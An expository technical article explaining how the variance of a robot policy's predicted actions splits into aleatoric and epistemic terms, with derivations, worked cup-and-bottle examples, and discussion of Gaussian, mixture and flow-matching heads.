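# Splitting the variance of a robot policy's actions into aleatoric and epistemic parts

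## A robot policy's actions and the two reasons they are uncertain

In robot learning, a policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps a robot's observations to its next action. The predicted action can be uncertain for two reasons. First, the people who demonstrated the task may have acted differently in the same situation. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. Second, the training data may include so few examples of a situation that networks which fit the data about equally well predict different actions there. This is epistemic uncertainty, which can be reduced by collecting more data from that situation. If we treat the network's weights as uncertain, the law of total variance splits the variance of the predicted action into an aleatoric term and an epistemic term.

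Suppose a robot arm has to reach for a cup. In one situation, a bottle stands between the gripper and the cup. Half of the demonstrators steered around it on the left and half on the right, and both ways work. In another situation, the path is clear, but the cup stands in the far corner of the table, where nobody put it while the data were being recorded. The predicted sideways motion of the gripper is spread out in both cases. At the bottle, the spread comes from the demonstrators' different choices, and a thousand more demonstrations would leave it unchanged. In the far corner, one trained network may stop ten centimetres short, while another, trained on the same data from a different random start, may drift towards the middle of the table, where the training cups stood. A few dozen demonstrations with the cup in that corner would probably bring the two networks' predictions together. A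 single variance computed over everything doesn't separate these cases, which is a problem when the robot can stop to ask for help.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, draw much the same distinction for robots. Epistemic uncertainty is about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. Their examples of aleatoric uncertainty are a task with more than one good solution, where demonstrators choose differently, and physical contact whose outcome is partly random.

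### Observations, actions and demonstrations

An observation is everything the policy receives at one moment. For SmolVLA, the policy that Keller and colleagues study, it comprises an image from a camera over the workspace, an image from a camera on the wrist, an instruction in ordinary language, and the robot's own state, such as the position of its arm. The action is a vector of real numbers. A typical one has seven: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Such actions are continuous, so two of them have a distance and a set of them has a mean and a variance, which is what makes a split of variance possible in the first place. (That the mean exists does not make it a sensible thing to do, as the bottle will show.)

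Most current policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. SmolVLA's chunk has 50 actions of seven numbers each, so each prediction is a point in a 350-dimensional space. Robots differ in how much of a chunk they execute before the policy predicts again. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026), simulated robots execute every action in chunks of eight or ten. In *MIMIC-D* (2025), a study of several robots moving around one another, the robots execute ten steps of each 25-step chunk.

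The policies discussed here learn from demonstrations through behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records observations and actions, and training then adjusts the network until its output matches the recorded actions. Collecting these recordings takes a lot of time and labour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 50 people at 13 institutions needed a year to collect the 76,000 trajectories in DROID, a large public dataset. The survey also cites an estimate that the largest datasets of this kind contain about a year of robot experience, whereas a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view a vision-language model's training data.

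According to the survey, delays in the steering interface and the operator's personal style also affect the trajectories, so some of the variety in the data has nothing to do with the task. The survey also indicates that how much new data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on what the data covers. In one study of single-task imitation, performance in new settings kept improving with the number of environments and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in environments already covered stopped helping beyond a threshold. Another thousand demonstrations of reaching for a cup in the middle of the table may therefore do very little to reduce the policy's epistemic uncertainty when the cup is in the corner.

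A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images, the robot's state and a language instruction and outputs actions. In the usual design, according to *ActionCache* (2026), a backbone network pre-trained on images and text produces an internal representation, which an action head turns into motion.

### What comes out of the policy

The simplest head outputs a single vector. Training usually penalises the squared distance to the demonstrated action, and the prediction that minimises this penalty is the mean of the demonstrated actions. Suppose the demonstrators avoided the bottle by moving the gripper 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, equally often. Always predicting "left" gives a penalty of 0 half of the time and 400 the other half, which averages 200. Predicting no sideways motion gives a penalty of 100 every time. Training therefore favours the straight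 path, which makes the gripper hit the bottle.

This happens on real robots. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (Wang, Dasari and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm had to push an object around an obstacle to a target, after training on 100 demonstrations, half passing on the left and half on the right. Plain regression succeeded in none of 20 trials. It could push well enough without the obstacle, where it had a 70% success rate after training on the same number of demonstrations. The paper's own controller, which picks the best of many candidate actions instead of regressing one, succeeded in 95% of the obstacle trials. In *MIMIC-D*, too, the regression policy averaged the demonstrated routes and cut through the central obstacle in nearly every run.

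Other heads output a distribution over actions. A Gaussian head outputs a mean and a variance for each number. At the bottle, its variance would correctly be large, but its mean would still point at the glass. A mixture head outputs several weighted Gaussians, so it can place one on each side. Some VLAs output discrete tokens instead of continuous values. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) contrasts heads that regress a chunk directly with heads that convert it into discrete tokens and predict these one after another, as a language model does with text.

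Generative heads have become the commonest choice in recent VLAs. They supply samples and no ready formula for the spread. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until an action chunk remains. A flow-matching policy does something similar with a learned velocity field. Its training procedure takes a demonstrated chunk and an array of random noise of the same size, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to output the direction from the noise to the chunk. To generate an action, the policy starts at fresh noise $x_0$ and follows the learned directions in $T$ small steps:

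$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \Delta t\; u_\theta(x_i, t_i), \qquad \Delta t = 1/T .$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $t_i$ is the time along the path from 0 to 1, and the last point $x_T$ is the chunk. SmolVLA takes ten steps. The starting noise is the action-generation noise. The same observation gives the same chunk if the weights and the noise are fixed, but with new noise a well-trained policy sometimes goes left at the bottle and sometimes right.

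Twenty runs of such a policy all use the same weights, so Lee and Har argue that the scatter in the actions mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty under one fixed model. In the far corner, all twenty samples might agree on the same wrong reach. The scatter is ambiguous even as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. *LM-X* (2026) notes that variety among samples does not by itself separate several valid ways of acting from control that is merely unpredictable. Keller and colleagues allow that scores from a single model can happen to track how well the training data cover a situation, but they regard such agreement as indirect, because no score of this kind can capture the uncertainty about the one function it comes from.

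### A probability for every set of weights

To get at that uncertainty one needs more than one network, and some rule for which networks count as plausible. Bayes' rule supplies it. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The posterior over parameters, the probability of a set of weights $\theta$ given the data, is

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\theta)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\, d\theta'} .$$

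The prior $p(\theta)$ is how plausible the weights $\theta$ are before any data are observed. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian centred on zero, which amounts to the penalty on large weights that most training procedures already include. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the recorded actions if the policy had the weights $\theta$. The denominator, $p(\mathcal{D})$ for short, is the product of the likelihood and the prior summed over every possible set of weights $\theta'$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

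A toy policy illustrates the rule. Its one parameter, $w$, is the probability of passing the bottle on the left, and it can be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with equal prior probability. Suppose there are four demonstrations, two on each side. Their likelihood is $w^2(1-w)^2$, or 0.0081, 0.0625 and 0.0081 for the three values. Dividing by the sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.10, 0.79 and 0.10. With forty demonstrations, twenty on each side, the posterior probability of the middle value is within about three parts in a billion of 1. The predicted probability of passing on the left is 0.5 in both cases, so the extra demonstrations remove nearly all the uncertainty about $w$ without making the direction of the next reach any more predictable.

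If the toy policy had a second parameter that mattered only when the cup was in the far corner, no demonstration would involve it. The parameter would drop out of the likelihood, and its posterior would equal its prior after four demonstrations or forty. Real networks share weights across situations, so demonstrated reaches to the middle of the table also constrain reaches to the corner to some extent, but nobody can tell by inspection how much.

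Averaging over the posterior gives the predictive distribution of the action $a$ for an observation $x$:

$$p(a \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(a \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta .$$

The total predictive variance is the variance of the actions we get by repeatedly drawing a set of weights from the posterior and sampling an action from the policy with those weights. It includes both the differences between networks and the variation in each network's actions.

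The integral is a sum of three terms for the toy policy, but it is impractical to compute for a network. Even a small network with 1,000 weights, each allowed only two values, has $2^{1000}$ possible settings, or about $10^{301}$, and computing the likelihood of each would require a pass through all the demonstrations. VLAs commonly have hundreds of millions or billions of weights, which are not limited to two values. Lee and Har identify the obstacle as the denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$, an integral over all possible weight settings.

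The usual way out is to average over a handful of networks. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, write the predictive distribution as

$$p(a \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(a \mid x, \theta_i),$$

with $M$ sets of weights $\theta_i$ drawn from the posterior. Drawing from the posterior is of course the hard part, so in practice the $\theta_i$ come from something that stands in for it, such as an ensemble of separately trained networks. Each such set of weights is a model draw. How good the stand-in is decides a great deal about how far one can trust the result.

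### Where the two words come from

"Aleatoric" means relating to chance and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. Both ideas are old in the study of probability, but the pair of terms reached machine learning largely through risk analysis, where engineers had practical reasons to distinguish them. One example is the 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the analysts treated the disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years as aleatoric, and their own uncertainty about many of the model's inputs as epistemic. Better measurements can reduce the uncertainty about the inputs, but they can't determine which disruptions will occur.

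Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, cite a 1996 paper by Hora and a 2009 paper by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In their example, nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, while someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up.

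Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the modeller is prepared to change. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. In a geometric example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two overlapping classes of data points become separable once a second feature is measured for each point. Similarly, suppose the demonstrators went left around the bottle whenever a stack of plates, outside the camera's view, blocked the right. To a policy with only that camera, the choice looks random, and more demonstrations will not change this. A second camera that shows the plates would make the choice predictable. A claim that some variation is aleatoric is therefore always relative to a particular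 set of sensors.

A few machine learning researchers used the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in the early 2010s. The terms spread after Gal's *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) and a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal on computer vision. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues then showed how to split uncertainty into the two parts for networks that receive a random input alongside the observed one. They gave one version based on entropy and another based on variance. The random input plays much the same role as the noise a flow-matching policy uses to generate actions, so the variance version applies to robots almost unchanged.

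In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) object that researchers use the word "epistemic" for densities, information gains and variances as if these were the same thing. They also object that the popular formulas, computed from a finite dataset, only estimate the uncertainty that further data would remove, and can estimate it badly. These objections are fair, and they are a reason to distinguish the computed quantities from the ideas they are meant to measure. The aleatoric term is the variance of the action within one model draw, averaged over draws. The epistemic term is the variance of the mean action across draws. Whether either term measures the uncertainty it is named after has to be tested empirically.

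Most of this work on VLAs dates from 2026. Römer and colleagues train small ensembles of flow-matching policies and compare their velocity fields. Lee and Har, who state the variance split explicitly for robot actions, randomly perturb the weights of a single trained policy and measure how much the predicted actions vary. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues put a Gaussian over the weights of the network's last layer and propagate its spread through the steps of the flow. Keller and colleagues keep the weights fixed and measure how far an observation lies from the training demonstrations in the policy's internal representation, which gives an unfamiliarity score but not a variance of actions.

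## The law of total variance for actions, derived and worked through

Take one number from the action, say the gripper's sideways displacement in centimetres, and call it $a$. For an observation $x$ and training data $\mathcal{D}$, Lee and Har write the split as

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric term}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{epistemic term}} .$$

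The operators inside the brackets hold the weights $\theta$ fixed and are taken over the randomness in a single network's output, such as the action-generation noise in a flow-matching policy or the Gaussian that a Gaussian head outputs. The operators with the subscript $\theta$ are taken over the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$. On the left-hand side, both the weights and the noise vary. The observation is fixed throughout, so each new camera image has its own pair of terms.

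### The proof

The proof rests on the law of total expectation, by which the overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by the size of the groups. Here each model draw is a group:

$$\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)\big].$$

This assumes that the training data influence the action only through the weights, as they do in an ordinary trained network. The law holds for $a^2$ as well as for $a$. Write $m(\theta)$ for the mean action of one draw and $v(\theta)$ for its variance. Then

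$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \mathcal{D}) &= \mathbb{E}(a^2 \mid x, \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \mathcal{D})^2 && \text{(definition of variance)}\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}(a^2 \mid x, \theta)\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[m(\theta)]\big)^2 && \text{(total expectation, twice)}\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[v(\theta) + m(\theta)^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[m(\theta)]\big)^2 && \text{(definition of variance within one draw)}\\
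&= \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[v(\theta)] + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}[m(\theta)] && \text{(definition of variance across draws)}
\end{aligned}$$

The identity requires the actions to have finite variance, but they don't have to be Gaussian, and the weights can follow any distribution. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2026) uses the same identity for networks whose distribution over weights changes with the input. Because the identity holds for any distribution over weights, the two terms adding up to the total is no evidence that the sampled weights resemble draws from the posterior.

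Lee and Har feed the same noise to several perturbed networks and take the variance of the resulting actions. This differs from the epistemic term, which averages each network's actions over the noise before taking the variance across networks. Suppose two networks each pass the bottle 10 cm to the left half of the time and 10 cm to the right otherwise, but the noise that sends one network left sends the other right. Their mean actions are identical, so the epistemic term is zero. For any given noise, however, their actions are 20 cm apart, so the fixed-noise variance is 100 cm². Averaged over the noise, the fixed-noise variance is never smaller than the epistemic term.

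### Three draws, two situations

Suppose the posterior consists of just three sets of weights, all equally probable. With the cup in the far corner, the three networks' mean actions are 1, 2 and 3 cm, and each network's own variance is 0.5 cm². The aleatoric term is the average of the three variances, 0.5. The overall mean is 2, so the epistemic term is

$$\frac{(1-2)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (3-2)^2}{3} \approx 0.667 .$$

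(The division is by three, not two, because the three draws are the whole posterior here and not a sample from it.)

For a cup in the middle of the table, where the demonstrators gripped the rim at various points, all three networks have learned the same distribution, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.167.

| Position of the cup | Means of the draws | Variance of each draw | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total |
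|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far corner | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| Middle of the table | 2, 2, 2 | 1.167 | 1.167 | 0 | 1.167 |

A monitor that tracked only the total variance would treat the two situations alike.

The same numbers are also prediction errors. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) interpret them this way for classification in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, and the interpretation carries over to actions. The total is the expected squared error of the best single prediction. In the far corner that prediction is 2, with an expected squared error of 1.167. Someone who knew which of the three networks was right would predict that network's mean instead and reduce the error to 0.5. The epistemic term, 0.667, is the size of this reduction. In the middle of the table it is zero, since all three networks have the same mean.

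The square root of the epistemic term, which is the standard deviation of the draws' means, can also bound prediction error. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) shows that the average cost predicted by a learned simulator differs from the true average by at most this standard deviation in expectation, provided that the true weights are themselves a draw from the posterior. In the far corner, the prediction of 2 cm is off by 1, 0 or 1 cm, depending on which draw is true, so the average error is 0.667 cm and the bound is 0.816 cm. The assumption about the true weights is strong. If the correct reach is 12 cm and no draw comes near it, the epistemic term is still 0.667, so the bound is still 0.816 cm even though the prediction is off by 10 cm.

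### Whole action vectors

An action has several numbers, and their errors can be related. Write $\mu_\theta(x)$ for the vector of mean actions under one draw and $\Sigma_\theta(x)$ for the covariance matrix within that draw. Haq gives the matrix form of the split:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\Sigma_\theta(x)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}_{\theta}\big[\mu_\theta(x)\big].$$

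The proof is the one above with the product $a_i a_j$ in place of $a^2$. The diagonal of each matrix contains the ordinary variance terms for the individual numbers, and the other entries describe which errors occur together. For SmolVLA's chunk of 350 numbers, each matrix has 61,425 distinct entries. An alarm compares a single number with a threshold, so some of this information has to be discarded.

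Suppose the action has two numbers, sideways and forward displacement. Within each draw the variances are 4 and 1. The draws agree on the sideways mean, but their forward means have a variance of 3. There are no correlations, so the total covariance matrix has a 4 in both places on the diagonal. Three common summaries treat this case very differently:

| Summary of the matrix | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
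|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Determinant | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The trace is the sum of the variances, which equals the expected squared distance between the action and its mean. It is the only one of these summaries that keeps the split additive. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues use the trace as their uncertainty score, and Lee and Har average the same kind of variances over the chunk to get theirs.

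The trace ignores all correlations, which can matter a lot in a chunk of actions. If a chunk has 50 successive displacements, each with a variance of 1 mm², the trace is 50 mm² however their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the gripper's final position also has a variance of 50 mm², a standard deviation of about 7 mm. If they are perfectly correlated, the variance is 2,500 mm² and the standard deviation is 50 mm. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues therefore check correlations separately when they compare an estimated covariance matrix with a reference from 6,000 posterior draws. On three simulated tasks, an older method, BayesDiff, recovered only 6% to 23% of the reference variance, and its error on a measure sensitive to correlations was 13 to 16 times the reference value. The paper's own method matched the trace to within 0.2% but the correlation measure only to within 10%.

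The trace also doesn't show which directions the variance lies in. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) compares a point that can lie anywhere on a unit sphere with one that always lies near one of two opposite poles. Both have a trace of exactly 1. The largest eigenvalue distinguishes them, since in three dimensions it is 1/3 for the first point and close to 1 for the second.

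Variance-based measures also depend on the scale of the predictions, as *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) points out. If an action combines metres of displacement with radians of rotation, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the displacement part of the trace by 10,000 and leaves the rotation part unchanged. Dividing each action component by its spread in the training data removes the units, but it also sets how many degrees of rotation are treated as being as bad as a centimetre of displacement.

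The determinant doesn't have this problem, because a change of units multiplies it by the same factor for every observation and leaves their ranking the same. But it is the product of the eigenvalues, so it is zero whenever one direction has no spread. The means of $M$ draws span at most $M-1$ directions, so the epistemic determinant of a seven-number action is always zero with fewer than eight draws. SmolVLA's chunk would need at least 351. One baseline that Römer and colleagues test sums the log variances over all time steps and action dimensions, which is the log-determinant of the matrix without its correlations. This works with two draws, but it falls towards minus infinity if all draws give exactly the same value for even one number, for example when they all keep the gripper open.

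The largest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction of greatest spread, and its eigenvector gives that direction, which helps an engineer see what the networks disagree about. The largest eigenvalues of the two parts don't generally sum to the largest eigenvalue of the total. In the example, they are 4 and 3, but the total's largest eigenvalue is 4 because the two kinds of spread are in different directions.

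Choosing the direction $u$ beforehand keeps both direction and additivity, because $u^\top a$ is a single number and its variance splits like that of any other scalar. If a chunk consists of displacements, we can set $u$ to 1 for every sideways displacement and 0 elsewhere. The variance of $u^\top a$ then measures the uncertainty in the gripper's final sideways position, including the effect of correlations between the displacements.

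### The entropy version

Entropy is another measure of spread. For a probability density $p$ it is $H = -\int p(a) \ln p(a)\, da$, and it has a split of its own:

$$H(a \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(a \mid x, \theta)\big] + I(a; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}).$$

The total entropy on the left is that of the predictive distribution, which pools all draws. The expected entropy, the average of the draws' own entropies, replaces the aleatoric term, and the mutual information $I$ replaces the epistemic term. $I$ is the average reduction in the action's entropy from learning the weights, which equals the average reduction in the weights' entropy from seeing one action in situation $x$. Depeweg and colleagues start from the reduction in the weights' entropy because they want to choose the data point from which they would learn the most about the weights.

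The two splits correspond to two ways of penalising a bad prediction. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) pairs variance with squared error and entropy with log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the observed outcome. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives both variance and mutual information from one construction by changing the loss.

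In the three-draw example, both versions lead to the same conclusion. If the draws are Gaussian, the mutual information is about 0.42 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) in the far corner and zero in the middle of the table.

The expected entropy depends on the units of the action, which makes it awkward to interpret on its own. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 mm has an entropy of 1.42 nats if we measure in millimetres and −0.88 if we measure in centimetres. The mutual information doesn't depend on the units, because it is a difference of two entropies and changing units shifts both by the same amount.

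Because mutual information does not depend on scale, it can be the same whether the draws disagree by a little or a lot. With $M$ equally weighted draws, it cannot exceed $\ln M$, which it reaches when the draws no longer overlap. Three very narrow draws at 1, 2 and 3 cm have a mutual information of about $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and so do three at 10, 20 and 30 cm. The epistemic variance is a hundred times larger in the second case, which matters if the robot is working next to a glass bottle.

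The $\ln M$ ceiling causes trouble in practice. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave a VLA the same images with increasingly vague instructions. Once the scores used the policy's observation embeddings as well as its last-layer features, every score rose as the instructions got vaguer except an approximation to mutual information, which was already stuck at $\ln M$. Sale and colleagues report a related objection from classification, that total entropy has a maximum and the aleatoric part is biased whenever there is epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of a continuous action has no maximum, so that objection doesn't apply to robots, but the $\ln M$ limit does.

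### Draws that agree on the mean and on little else

The variance split can miss disagreement between networks when their mean actions are equal. Suppose the posterior contains two equally probable networks. At the bottle, network A moves the gripper 10 cm left or right, each with probability 1/2. Network B goes straight ahead with probability 3/4 and moves 20 cm left or right with probability 1/8 each. Both have a mean of zero. A's variance is $10^2 = 100$, and B's is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 20^2 = 100$. The aleatoric term is therefore 100 and the epistemic term is zero.

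But A never touches the bottle, and B hits it three times out of four. The mutual information between the action and the network is $\ln 2$, the maximum for two networks, because any single action identifies the network that produced it. A millimetre of random jitter would make the actions continuous and change almost nothing. If one of the two networks is right, one more demonstration at the bottle would show which. Data can remove this uncertainty, but the variance split puts all of it in the aleatoric term.

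Guilhoto and colleagues tested how much this matters for collecting data. They trained ensembles of eight networks with mixture heads and compared different scores for choosing which inputs to label next. One problem simulated five coupled particles, each of which can settle in either of two wells, so networks can agree on a particle's mean position and disagree about the wells. After 1,100 labels, the test loss was 71 when the data were chosen by an approximation to mutual information, 122 with epistemic variance, and 518 with random choice. On a problem with a single output number, the gap was much smaller, 1.99 against 2.06. All three of their problems were synthetic and none involved a robot, but the two wells resemble the two sides of the bottle.

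Mutual information is hard to compute for robot policies. The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no closed formula, so Guilhoto and colleagues compute a lower bound on the mutual information by subtracting an upper bound on the networks' own entropies from a lower bound on the total entropy. Even this requires a density for each network. A flow-matching policy readily supplies only samples, and estimating entropy from samples can become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Means and variances are much easier to get, which is a good reason to use the variance split for a 350-number chunk, as long as one keeps the example of networks A and B in mind.

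### What the policy can see and what it can represent

Whether a given spread in actions is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the observation. For example, the demonstrators went left whenever a stack of plates outside the camera's view blocked the right. With one camera, every well-trained network goes 10 cm left or 10 cm right with equal probability, so the aleatoric term is 100 cm² and the epistemic term is zero.

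Suppose we now add a camera that shows the plates and record a few new demonstrations. Suppose also that half of the model draws have learned to use the plates to choose a side, and half still ignore them. When the plates block the right, the first half always go left, with a mean of −10 and a variance of 0. The other half have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. The aleatoric term drops to 50, and the epistemic term rises to 25. After many more demonstrations, all draws go left in this case, and both terms are close to zero.

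| What the policy has to go on | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, many demonstrations | 100 | 0 |
| Two cameras, few demonstrations | 50 | 25 |
| Two cameras, many demonstrations | 0 | 0 |

Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that extra features generally lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026) and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (2023) both treat measuring additional features as a reformulation of the problem, so the value of 100 was correct for the original one. More demonstrations still won't help the policy with one camera. When the aleatoric term is large, it is therefore worth asking what the demonstrators could see that the policy can't.

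The model class affects the split in much the same way. If the camera shows the plates but the network shrinks the image until they disappear, the choice of side looks as random as it did without the camera. A network that kept more detail could learn it. Haq's main experiments constrain the split in advance by giving all networks one fixed noise variance, so the aleatoric term is the same for every input and any difference in total variance between inputs comes from the epistemic term.

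According to Guilhoto and colleagues, the expected entropy approaches its true value with more data only if each network can represent the true distribution. On a synthetic problem whose outputs form up to three clusters, networks with five-component mixture heads reached a test loss of 24.72 and networks with a single Gaussian reached 47.76, compared with a best possible loss of 22.98. Variance can be correct even when the network can't represent the distribution. A single Gaussian that fits the demonstrations at the bottle as well as it can has the correct variance of 100, although its shape is wrong. Its entropy is 3.7 nats, whereas two narrow peaks with a millimetre of jitter have an entropy of −0.2 nats.

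A policy that outputs a single vector cannot represent any spread, so its aleatoric term is zero for every observation. At the bottle, well-trained networks of this kind all predict the same straight path, so the epistemic term is also close to zero. The total variance is therefore close to zero even though the action knocks the bottle over.

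## Reading the variance within one model from each kind of policy

To compute the aleatoric term, we need $\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)$ for each model draw. Some policies output this variance directly. Others output only actions, so we have to run them repeatedly on the same input and measure the variance of the results. Either way, we get the trained network's variance, which matches the variance in the demonstrators' actions only if the network has learned it correctly.

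### Regression and Gaussian heads

When a policy's head outputs a single vector, the variance within one draw is zero. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two VLAs that Lee and Har perturb, has such a head.

Instead of zero, one can use a fixed residual variance, the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions on demonstrations kept out of training. Suppose one recorded moment in twenty is at the bottle, where the average squared error is 100 cm², and the error elsewhere averages 1 cm². The fixed variance is then $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 1 = 5.95$ cm², which is far too small at the bottle and about six times too large everywhere else. A constant makes the total variance more realistic on average, but it can't show where the demonstrators varied.

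A Gaussian head outputs a mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$, and the second output is the variance we want. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action, which up to a constant is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\big(a - \mu_\theta(x)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma_\theta^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma_\theta^2(x) .$$

The fraction is large when the network makes a big error with a small predicted variance. The logarithm stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. At the bottle, the best mean is 0 and the squared error is always 100. A predicted variance of 25 gives a loss of 3.61, a variance of 400 gives 3.12, and a variance of 100 gives the minimum, 2.80. In general, the best variance is the average squared error around the predicted mean, so it also includes any error in that mean. Networks usually output $\ln \sigma^2$ so that the variance stays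 positive.

The gradient of this loss with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu - a)/\sigma^2$, so the network corrects its mean slowly wherever it predicts a large variance. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) uses a common remedy, the β-NLL loss, which multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. With $\beta = 1$, the network learns the mean exactly as it would under squared error.

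### Exploration noise

Policies trained by reinforcement learning often have Gaussian heads too, but their variance sets how widely the algorithm searches for better actions. In behaviour cloning, training moves the predicted variance towards the spread of the demonstrators' actions. Reinforcement learning has no recorded actions to match, so the algorithm tries actions around the mean and shifts the mean towards those that earned more reward. An engineer decides how wide this search is, for example by setting the initial variance, adding a bonus for randomness to the objective, or narrowing the search on a schedule.

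Suppose the policy explores with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so its variance is 4 cm². If the engineer halves the standard deviation, the variance drops to 1 cm², even though the cup, the table and the gripper haven't changed. In some implementations, the variance doesn't depend on the observation at all. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Proximal Policy Distillation, whose released code predicts a mean for each input but uses the same diagonal covariance for all of them. An aleatoric term computed from that policy would be the same whether the robot was in front of the bottle or an empty table.

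A variance that the network learns separately for each observation is more informative, but mainly about the reward. It tends to shrink where imprecise movements reduce the reward and can stay large where they don't. Randomness in the world, such as a cup that sometimes slips, affects what happens after the action, so it need not appear in the action's variance. Engineers also often turn exploration off for deployment and execute the mean, which makes the correct value of $\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)$ zero.

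### Mixture heads and the two sides of the bottle

A mixture head outputs $K$ Gaussians with weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$, all of which depend on the observation. The training loss is $-\ln \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(a; \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. The variance has a closed form, so one run of the network is enough:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta) = \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{within components}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between components}}, \qquad \bar\mu = \sum_k \pi_k \mu_k .$$

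At the bottle, a well-trained head has one component at −10 cm and one at +10 cm, each with weight 1/2. The overall mean is 0, so the variance between components is $\tfrac12 \times 10^2 + \tfrac12 \times 10^2 = 100$ cm². If the demonstrators' actions on each side had a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the variance within components adds 0.25 cm².

Both routes are safe, and the mean of the two hits the bottle. If a cup instead sits behind a frosted screen, and the recorded reaches scatter around its true position with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the variance is again 100 cm², but the mean is the best action available and most individual samples miss. A robot therefore can't decide from the variance alone whether to execute the mean, a sample or nothing. The variance also depends on how many demonstrators took each route. If a share $p$ of them went left, the variance is $400\,p(1-p)$. With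 90% on the left it falls to 36 cm², although neither route has become safer.

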